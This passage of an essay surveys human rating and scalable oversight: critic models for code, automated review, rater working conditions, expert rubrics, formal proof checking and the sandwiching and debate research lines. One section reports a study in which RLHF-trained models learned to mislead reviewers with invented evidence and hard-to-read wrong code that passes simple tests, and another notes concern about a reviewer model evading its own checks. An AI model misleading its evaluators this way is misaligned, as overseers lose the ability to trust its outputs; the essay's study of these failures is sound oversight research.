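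A critic that makes more comments is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques of a program and chose the one with the highest reward-model score, after adding a bonus for each passage it commented on. They could adjust the balance between missed and invented bugs by changing the bonus, because a larger bonus favoured longer critiques.

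Suppose 100 programs contain 30 serious bugs between them, and a critic reviews them all at two settings:

| Setting | Comments | Real bugs found | False alarms | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Thorough | 60 | 24 | 36 | 6 |

The thorough setting finds nine more bugs than the cautious one but raises 31 more false alarms. If a programmer needs ten minutes to check each comment, the cautious setting takes about 13 minutes of checking per bug found, while the additional nine bugs take about 44 minutes each. That is little time to spend on a bug that could expose customers' files, but a lot for one that affects only one training example out of thousands.

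False alarms can also make the ratings worse. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that contractors sometimes rated answers wrongly after seeing a problem the critic model had invented. If many raters accept the same kind of false alarm, the model being trained learns from it. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between thoroughness and false alarms was best for RLHF, because finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a model separately for each one. They did find that a contractor working with CriticGPT made fewer false claims than a model working alone that wrote equally thorough critiques.

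### Whether the ratings improved

Finding more bugs should lead to better ratings, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In one test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

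The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much the critiques helped people find errors. CriticGPT had flagged the answers in the first group as flawed, so that group probably contained more bad answers to begin with. Some contractors may also have believed mistaken critiques. Still, the test turned up hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI had considered perfect.

A second test was closer to what raters do in RLHF. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem passed all the tests, without running any code. Critiques made no significant difference. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, but the critic got only one attempt at each critique. It was an early version and couldn't spot the bugs. The contractors' accuracy also fell steeply as the problems got harder.

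### Training a model on weak feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how rewarding a model for seeming right during training affects people's judgement.

The study used two tasks. In the first, 35 native English speakers hired on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, answered questions about QuALITY stories. Each had three minutes to read what they could of the story and choose between two answers, one of which a model had defended with an argument. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a Python program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

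A correct judgement earned $3 on the stories and up to $9 on the programs. Someone who used the full time and was always right could earn as much as $60 an hour on the stories and $54 an hour on the programs. One flaw was that a programming reviewer who was unsure earned no more by saying so than by guessing with moderate confidence. But the same rule applied before and after training, so it can't easily explain a change between the two.

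The researchers trained the story model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about the stories, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This crude reward correlated with human judgements (0.59) almost as well as two people's judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

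| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved the output | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Human judgements that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

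The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model did worse than chance, even though they put in no less effort. The story reviewers used all three minutes in both conditions, and the programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

On the stories, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. In programming, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer tried, whereas some of the trained model's passed all three to five tests. Suppose a wrong program has a 40% chance of failing each simple test. It passes three independent tests with probability $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$. If training cuts the failure rate on simple tests to 10%, the probability rises to $0.9^3 \approx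 0.73$, even if the program still fails on large or unusual inputs. In one example, only the trained model's program fooled the reviewer, though it passed just 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. Reviewers who couldn't follow a program relied on tests instead, but training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests.

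### A dispute about the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code used by Wen and colleagues and disputed their description of the training as standard RLHF. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened text was not enough to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw none of the story. Under these conditions, a model can learn to make its answers more convincing but not more accurate.

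Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward. Under roughly the original conditions, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the 2024 paper. Their trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

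The shortened stories don't explain the whole difference. When Chandna and colleagues went back to using them but kept the other changes, the model learned little, yet accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore also depend on the older model or its prompt.

The original researchers replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception, and they thought shortened inputs were common outside the richest laboratories. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, much as the debate studies had hidden stories from judges.

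That is a fair reason to hide the story from the reward model, but not to hide it from the model in training. The debate studies also gave judges some protection, such as software that verified quotations. The story results are therefore poor evidence about what ordinary RLHF does.

The programming result is better supported. Its training software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions were intact, and the reward did measure a small part of correctness. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with people, so the finding that human reviewers approved more wrong outputs still holds for the models Wen and colleagues trained. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it was more accurate and misled people far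 less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the weak reward caused much of the problem.

### What programmers still lacked

These reviewers made mistakes even though they knew how to program. Someone with five years of Python experience may never have used the library a program depends on. In another example from McAleese and colleagues, CriticGPT produced comments on a short encryption program. One comment was that the name of an imported library could clash with that of an outdated and insecure one, and another was that the program discarded a tag meant to reveal tampering. At least one of the critic's comments on the program was made up. A programmer who had never used the library would need to look it up to know which comments were made up.

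Lack of time probably limited Wen and colleagues' students, who used more than nine of their ten minutes. It seems a weaker explanation for the short reviews by OpenAI's contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. Reviewers may feel they are done once they find one serious bug, in which case clearer instructions could help more than extra time. Neither study varied how much time reviewers had or used specialists in the code under review, so they don't establish how well the best reviewers could do.

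Competent raters do make one difference to the case for critiques. They can often check a comment by running the program.

### Automated review at OpenAI

In 2024, OpenAI said it was starting to build models like CriticGPT into its rating process. By December 2025, its researchers considered CriticGPT itself unsuitable for practical use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. CriticGPT read short, isolated answers, but the new reviewer can search a whole codebase and run the code. In tests, GPT-5 found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it had this access.

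The reviewer examines every pull request at OpenAI, meaning every proposed change to shared code. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They want a comment to appear only if its expected value is positive:

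$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

In the earlier example, 75% of the cautious critic's comments were correct, but only nine of the 40 comments added by the thorough setting (22.5%) were. Suppose each comment takes ten minutes to check and each false alarm wastes another five. A cautious comment is then worth making if fixing a real bug saves more than 15 minutes, while an added comment is worth making only if the fix saves more than about an hour.

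By contrast, when OpenAI trains models to write code, it relies on automated checks and prefers an over-sensitive checker that catches as many mistakes as possible, since no programmer has to read each warning. The checker can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to infer what the developer wanted.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is still effective on code that Codex wrote.

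These figures measure whether programmers act on comments, which isn't quite the same as whether the comments are right. They also don't count the bugs that the reviewer misses. Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so it may not comment on a mistake it can't recognize. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is learning to evade its own checks. In a separate test, which included only problems that people had already identified, cutting the reviewer's computing budget hurt its performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code.

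In a talk about the system, Trębacz called it scalable oversight in practice, although *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of that at a frontier laboratory. The disagreement is partly about definition. OpenAI uses a critic model daily but hasn't shown that people with the critic can reliably judge code they couldn't judge alone. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

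### Who reviews AI-written code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub and found that 61% had received no review. Of the rest, AI alone had reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both 31%, so a person had reviewed only about 16% of all the pull requests.

In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare AI-written and human-written pull requests, their counts imply that people had reviewed about the same share of each, 30% and 31% respectively. The comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as an order to fix an error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Many of the remaining comments, such as "thanks", also contained no evaluation.

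Programmers say they review AI-written code more strictly than human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% reported demanding more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If some doubt remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. In the survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the code had passed its automated tests. The gap was largest for changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, with 146 respondents rating the AI version lower and 21 rating it higher. This survey probably exaggerates the difference, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation.

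*Plausible Is Not Enough* casts doubt on whether this caution changes decisions. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. They told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had, but this had no clear effect on the developers' decisions. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which fits the trouble that Wen and colleagues' reviewers had with tangled programs.

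AI models increasingly help judge the reviewers as well. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that look plausible but are wrong. AI agents applied the rules for labeling the 90 changes, and the three researchers each checked 30. For one part of the study, two Claude models classified the content of the reviews and one of them settled their disagreements, but no person checked the classifications.

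## What changed when the raters changed

In 2020, OpenAI got reliable ratings by paying contractors by the hour, training them and answering their questions. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, companies needed far more ratings, and much of the work went through chains of vendors that offered little of this. Some companies also began paying physicians, lawyers and scientists to judge answers in their own fields. These changes allow a rough, uncontrolled comparison between hurried contractors and experts.

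### Paying for people and getting a chatbot

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical papers (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They recorded keystrokes to see whether workers typed or pasted their summaries, and trained a classifier to recognize machine-written text. They estimated from this evidence that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

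The workers had a financial reason to use a chatbot, because it can summarize a text in seconds. Summarizing is also unusually easy to hand to a chatbot, and the researchers didn't know whether the estimate would hold for other kinds of work. Choosing between two answers takes only a click, so a rater gains less by asking a chatbot, unless the answers are long or hard to check.

Part of the problem came from how researchers set up the task. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), about 30% of workers used language models when the instructions didn't mention them. Asking workers not to use them and disabling copy and paste cut that share by about half.

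If many raters consult the same chatbot, its mistakes become shared errors. Suppose 40% of raters paste a question into a chatbot that picks the wrong answer, while the other 60% judge for themselves and are right 80% of the time. The share of correct ratings is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$$

A large panel would now probably vote for the wrong answer, even though most of its members did the work honestly and well. The deciding votes would come from the chatbot, so the result would be a poor measure of human judgement.

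### Google's raters

Many of the people who rate answers from Google's Gemini models work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Until December 2024, they could skip questions far outside their expertise, such as a specialized one about cardiology. TechCrunch then obtained internal correspondence about a new guideline, which Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* quotes as "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

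In Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024), Google replied that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms and are useful in aggregate for measuring how well its systems work. It added that a rater without expertise can still give feedback on matters such as formatting.

That is a fair defence if Google judges formatting and accuracy separately. A single overall score would be more of a problem. One answer about a heart drug might have a clear layout but the wrong dose, while another has a poor layout but the right dose. A rater who can judge only the layout will prefer the one with the wrong dose. Before the change, that rater could have left the question to someone else.

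Raters also had little time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* recounts a 2023 Bloomberg report that contractors checking answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, worked at great speed for as little as $14 an hour. In September 2025, the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's investigation into the working lives of Google's raters, the opening of which appears in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. According to summaries of the investigation, raters once had 30 minutes for a task. This fell to as little as ten minutes according to AllMind, or to 15 according to a reader's comment on Slashdot (2025).

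Even 15 minutes is very little time for checking facts. In the later experiments by Jain and colleagues, the raters had practice and a search engine, and they checked an average of 13 sentences an hour. At that pace, a rater could check about three sentences in 15 minutes, or six or seven in half an hour. An answer of several hundred words may contain 20 or more sentences, so a rater with so little time must take most of it on trust, however well they know the subject.

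Google told the Guardian that raters work for its suppliers and that their ratings, one of many measures it combines, don't directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, hurried ratings would mislead Google about the quality of its answers without training the errors into the model. The press reports describe working conditions, and none compares the accuracy of ratings before and after the limits changed.

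Many of these raters were well educated. Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, including writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees, according to Business Standard. Allwork.Space (2025) reports that GlobalLogic paid its own super raters $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other contractors earned $18 to $22 for the same tasks. GlobalLogic's workers also complained of time limits that put speed ahead of quality. The Christian Science Monitor found that recruiters sought out people with doctorates in the humanities, including an assistant professor of anthropology. An anthropologist may be an excellent judge of prose, but is no more an expert on chemotherapy than anyone else without medical training.

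Higher pay has not always made the work better organized. For *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, Bitter (2026) interviewed four people who had rated or trained AI through a new Uber business. They earned more per hour than in similar jobs but described chaotic schedules and dismissals without a clear reason.

### A program for experts that filled with spam

Scale AI, which had supplied OpenAI's raters in 2019, later ran a program called "Bulba Experts" to help train Google's AI. The program was supposed to employ experts in various fields. But according to internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained in 2025, as reported by Futurism, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models between March 2023 and April 2024, and many of them were still paid.

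Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to find and remove spam before work reached customers. It knew that quality varied, and labelled individual contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating" in spreadsheets it had left open to the public, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents don't show how much of the spam reached Google.

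Describing a workforce as expert is therefore weak evidence that experts did the work. A customer who found these ratings unreliable might conclude that even specialists can't judge the model, when many of the raters weren't specialists or hadn't tried.

### Specialists and scoring guides

OpenAI published two tests in 2025 that describe their experts in detail. For *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties. For each of the test's 5,000 conversations about health, physicians wrote a scoring guide, or rubric, listing what a reply should and shouldn't do and how many points each item is worth.

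Suppose a user describes a relative with chest pain. The guide might give 10 points for saying to call an ambulance at once, 5 for asking about other symptoms and 5 for plain language, and take away 4 for suggesting a drug that could do harm. A reply that mentions the ambulance in plain language but also suggests the drug scores

$$\frac{10 + 5 - 4}{10 + 5 + 5} = 0.55$$

A rater comparing two replies has to decide how much a dangerous suggestion matters relative to an omission. A physician who writes a scoring guide makes that decision once, in advance, and graders can then use it to score any number of replies. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 did the routine scoring. On a sample of items that physicians had also scored, its verdicts matched those of other physicians better than the average physician's did in five of the test's seven areas.

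The method still needs someone to think of every important item. If a reply recommends a dangerous drug that the guide doesn't mention, it loses no points. A cardiologist writing the guide is less likely to leave out such a drug than a general rater is, but a guide written in advance can't cover a mistake nobody expected.

HealthBench also contains a small test of what experts add to a model. Some physicians wrote replies without AI, while others tried to improve replies written by OpenAI's models. The second group raised the scores of replies from the September 2024 models but not those from the April 2025 models. This result doesn't mean physicians had nothing left to contribute, since other physicians wrote the scoring guides, and doctors don't normally write long chat messages.

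*GDPval*, a test by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), used a broader set of experts, drawn from 44 occupations including law, nursing, engineering and film editing. Every expert needed at least four years' experience in their occupation, and the average was 14. Candidates also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz after training. The experts wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. These tasks took a professional about seven hours on average.

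Other experts from the same occupation then compared the model's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, compared with three to five seconds for the Atari contractors of 2017. The 60,000 choices used to train OpenAI's 2019 summarizer would take one person about 30 years of full-time work at an hour each.

Despite this care, two experts agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI's web-search contractors had agreed 73% of the time in 2021, and its summarization contractors 69% to 73% in 2020. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and the treatment of ties differ. Experts could also be better judges than contractors and still agree at similar rates, just as two lawyers may both recognize that two briefs are sound but disagree about which is better.

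An automated grader agreed with the GDPval experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which they agreed with each other. The grader may still be a poor substitute for the experts, because it can reach such a figure by picking up on whatever they usually prefer, including layout, and miss the rare error that only an experienced person would catch.

### Questions that a search engine could not answer

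The physicians and lawyers had knowledge, time and decent instructions, so these projects can't show which of the three mattered most. GPQA, the science test that sandwiching researchers hoped to use, comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. Specialists got 65% of its questions right, while skilled people from other fields got only 34% despite having plenty of time and access to the web.

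Those outsiders had most of what Google's raters lacked. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), who built the test, chose people with a doctorate or studying for one, and paid them a bonus for correct answers.

This is the clearest case of raters being unable to judge answers even under better working conditions. A physicist with a browser can look up every term in a question about organic chemistry and still not know which reaction comes first. But the gap between specialists and outsiders is partly a product of the test's design. Question writers earned extra when specialists answered correctly and outsiders did not, so the test contains the questions on which expertise matters most. An ordinary medical or legal question may be much easier to look up. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, the best searchers reached about 90% accuracy on questions in medicine, law and an invented language, but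 those questions had only two options.

The specialists lost 35 points, and clear mistakes that they later recognized as their own account for only about nine of them. The other 26 are harder to explain. Some questions may have had a wrong or debatable official answer, and a specialist in one part of chemistry may know little about another. A laboratory can treat an expert's verdict on a question at the edge of their field as evidence, but not as the truth.

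Models have since outscored the specialists. In September 2024, OpenAI recruited new experts with doctorates to answer the hardest 198 questions. They scored 69.7%, while its o1 model scored 78%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% on the same questions. At that level, flaws in the questions could account for many of the remaining errors. A laboratory that wants people to judge such a model's scientific work can no longer assume that a person with a doctorate in the right field knows better than the model.

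### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians usually know enough to judge a proof in their own area, but in October 2026 they ran out of time to do so. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. The average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the cost of that computing power very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

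Checking a result takes far more work than producing it. If a specialist needs two working weeks to check one manuscript, checking all 722 would take nearly 29 years of full-time work. Only a handful of people may be qualified to check each one.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after releasing them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), the proof used +1 where the paper's own convention required −1. With the correct sign, a count was no longer zero, so the proof could not use a theorem that required it to be zero. Two other manuscripts relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

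Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low number, but it depends on how much anyone had managed to check in a day, so it isn't an error rate. Mathematicians' own papers contain errors too. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich reports the results of using AI to look for counterexamples to the claims in recent preprints. Of 656 papers posted before August 2026, about 6% had an error that required reworking a central claim, and another 30% had an error that was simple to fix. Among 137 papers from August and September, the figures were 1.5% and 16%. Gehrunger's colleagues increasingly run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain part of the improvement, although 1.5% of 137 is only two papers.

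### What a proof checker takes over

Some of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the rules of logic. Mathematicians can write in a paper that a step is clear or follows by a similar argument, but Lean accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and theorems already proved.

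Until recently, people had to translate proofs into such a language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had written in 11 days.

Checking a proof in Lean removes the part of refereeing that most resembles rating, which is reading line after line for an easily missed slip. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard points out in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code. A tired referee might have let the proof use a theorem that required a count of zero without a proof that the count was zero, but Lean would not have.

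About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had formalized the main results of 300 of the remaining 719, or 42%. But Buzzard found that, of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, while its Lean code covers only a corollary in the paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and thinks it released what was ready.

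### What people still have to read

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper's theorem means. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as meaningful. This does no harm here, because nobody can prove a false statement.

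A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the code excluded zero but covered only exponents that are multiples of four. That statement is true, and Fermat proved the key case in the seventeenth century. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only that the code had passed might believe it covered the whole theorem. DeepMind's raters faced a similar problem in 2022, when an answer could match its quoted source perfectly and still be false as a reply to the question.

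An expert in Lean can usually spot such a mistake in a short statement in a minute or two. Other statements rest on definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 additional lines of code. Another company, Axiom, has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition might well have made the theorem false.

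Someone also has to run the code. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean had a bug in 2026 that could have caused it to accept a false proof. Checks for problems like these are mostly mechanical, and other programs can repeat them. But someone who knows the subject has to decide whether a definition captures what mathematicians mean by a word.

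Formal checking therefore reduces how much people must read, often enormously, but an expert must still read the rest. Buzzard wrote that, as of mid-November, nobody had systematically done these checks on OpenAI's release, though there was no reason to expect them to fail. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and other specialists in formal proof support translating mathematics into code on a large scale but warn that doing it badly and in a hurry could cause lasting damage.

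Besides objecting to the pace, DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think hundreds of unread manuscripts at once will use up the human attention that mathematics needs. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it and using it in other work, all of which takes attention. This is a weak argument about truth, because a correctly stated theorem is true if Lean accepts the proof, whether or not anyone reads it. It is a stronger argument about what the proofs are for. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more enthusiastic about the release but also wants people to understand the ideas so that they can do new things with them. Aaronson adds that the alternative is to leave the understanding to AI models too.

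On 15 October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adjust. Part of that is computing power and access to models, and the money will fund workshops and conferences where mathematicians can work through AI-written results. If the whole sum went to the October release, it would amount to about $21,000 per manuscript.

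## What the rater failures were taken to show

Oversight researchers had expected for years that people wouldn't be able to check everything a capable model produces. But most of their early evidence about people came from contractors and crowdworkers who rated summaries, search answers and arguments about short stories. Some researchers saw those raters' mistakes as a preview of the difficulty everyone would eventually have in checking models' work. Several of them had worked with raters before running the 2022 experiments, but that doesn't prove the mistakes prompted the experiments.

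### Documented and likely influence

The best-documented link is between OpenAI's 2020 summarization project and sandwiching. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra writes that the project did better than the simplest way of training on human ratings, and credits quality control, methods of combining ratings, easier questions and training for the workers. Cotra drew this lesson from repairs to the rating process as well as from its failures, and expected such details to matter for later alignment methods too.

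Some of these researchers worked with raters because they already expected human judgement to fall short. According to Cotra, Christiano led the 2020 project out of concern about long-term risks from AI, and a comparable paper might otherwise have taken another year or so to appear. A commenter from OpenAI wrote that Cotra's proposal resembled work already under way there, "largely thanks to Paul's influence". OpenAI was also hiring social scientists to study human judges in February 2019, seven months before it published the summarizer that copied its sources.

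The evidence that earlier rater failures shaped the critique study is mostly shared authorship. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang worked on the summarization papers of 2020 and 2021 and then on the 2022 critique paper. They had seen raters' written explanations expose faulty reference summaries, and had seen raters struggle with books they lacked time to read. This probably had some effect on their next project. But in their introduction, Saunders and colleagues justify the work on the grounds that models were already writing complex code and answering open questions about the world, and that checking such work takes a lot of effort and expertise. They trace the idea of AI assistance to the proposals of 2018. They also warn about what a model might learn from careless evaluators, but don't mention the copying of 2019.

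Bowman worked on both of the 2022 debate studies and on the sandwiching study. The stated motive for sandwiching was again to prepare for more capable future systems. Bowman and colleagues considered scalable oversight techniques often unnecessary and cumbersome for the models of the day. The debate results may have influenced the design of the sandwiching study, since both projects used the same kind of story. But the second debate paper came out only weeks before the sandwiching paper, so it probably came too late to have much influence.

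The debate failures did change later debate research. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) reported that judges did no better after reading arguments, and Bowman later added that a follow-up with counterarguments had failed too. He remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with such tight limits on time and discussion. The group concluded that its experiment was badly suited to showing a benefit, not that people can't judge debates. A member of the group later said they were looking for bigger gaps in expertise between debaters and judges, and gave GPQA, the test of specialist science questions, as an example.

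Christiano drew a similar distinction in a comment on Bowman's post. He strongly suspected that longer debates could handle these questions, and wrote that if they couldn't, it would significantly change his view of debate or "the nature of human reasoning". On this view, researchers can draw conclusions about people from a failed experiment only after trying a reasonable range of formats.

### Raters as stand-ins for everyone

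Cotra describes work of this kind as "a microcosm of the long-term AI alignment problem". The argument is that supervision depends on the gap between the supervisor and the model. A layperson checking medical advice from a model that knows more medicine is in roughly the position a doctor will be in once models know more than doctors. The underlying worry, as Ansh Radhakrishnan states it in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), is that supervised learning may not work well when the model is more capable than its labelers, because it relies heavily on the labelers being more capable.

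In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike says that supervising an agent smarter than humans is in some sense equivalent to supervising an agent on hard tasks, because hard tasks need smart agents and are what people want them for. On this view, a rater who struggles with a difficult answer today already faces a small version of the problem of supervising smarter agents.

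In *Artificial sandwiching* (2022), Bowman extended the idea by proposing to replace the non-expert people with weaker models. Researchers could then test methods cheaply and later adapt the good ones for people. This makes sense if the gap in ability is what matters. One commenter objected that it leaves out the most interesting part of the human version, where the model has to find out what a person wants. Multiple-choice questions hide this difficulty because everyone already agrees on what counts as a good answer.

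The comparison is most persuasive as a way of testing methods. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* argues that if a method lets non-experts with an AI reach expert performance, that is evidence that experts using the same method could get reliable superhuman performance. Cotra adds the important condition that the method should work in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability. If one method raised the accuracy of laypeople to that of medical students, and of medical students to that of doctors, it would be odd, though possible, for it not to help doctors.

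Cotra also suggests ways to test oversight methods after models outperform the best experts. Researchers could train one stock-picking model on feedback from hedge fund analysts and another on feedback from ordinary people, giving both groups the same AI assistance. If the assistance supplies what people lack, the two models should behave similarly. But they could also behave similarly because both groups accepted the same mistake from the assistant, so researchers could compare them with a third model trained on which stocks actually went up.

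Cotra acknowledges that sandwiching experiments deliberately avoid using the best overseers for the job. A non-expert's failure in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well people in general can judge, but the experiment can still show whether a method closes the gap.

### Raters who needed better working conditions

In most of the failures that OpenAI and Google encountered in practice, raters lacked something ordinary, such as a clear standard, enough time or a reason to be careful. After OpenAI changed the pay, training and instructions of the people rating summaries, their judgements matched those of researchers. On this account, researchers mistook the effects of badly designed jobs for a limit of the human mind.

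*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives this view a theoretical basis by treating judges as people who vary in skill and can improve. The superforecasters that Irving and Askell take as a model stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also helped forecasters in general, and the benefit was measurable one to two years later. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the same is true of judging arguments, and whether researchers can identify good judges without knowing the right answers.

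They also separate skill at judging arguments from knowledge of a subject. Expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but the ability to notice that an argument doesn't follow might transfer better. If it does, a laboratory could train one group of judges for many subjects. Otherwise, good results on questions with known answers would be a poor reason to trust the same judges elsewhere.

In one of Irving and Askell's informal experiments, a judge's failure had little to do with ability. Two experts, one of them lying, debated whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. Several laypeople read the finished transcript. Even the layperson who had been present during the debate picked the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge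 ask questions throughout.

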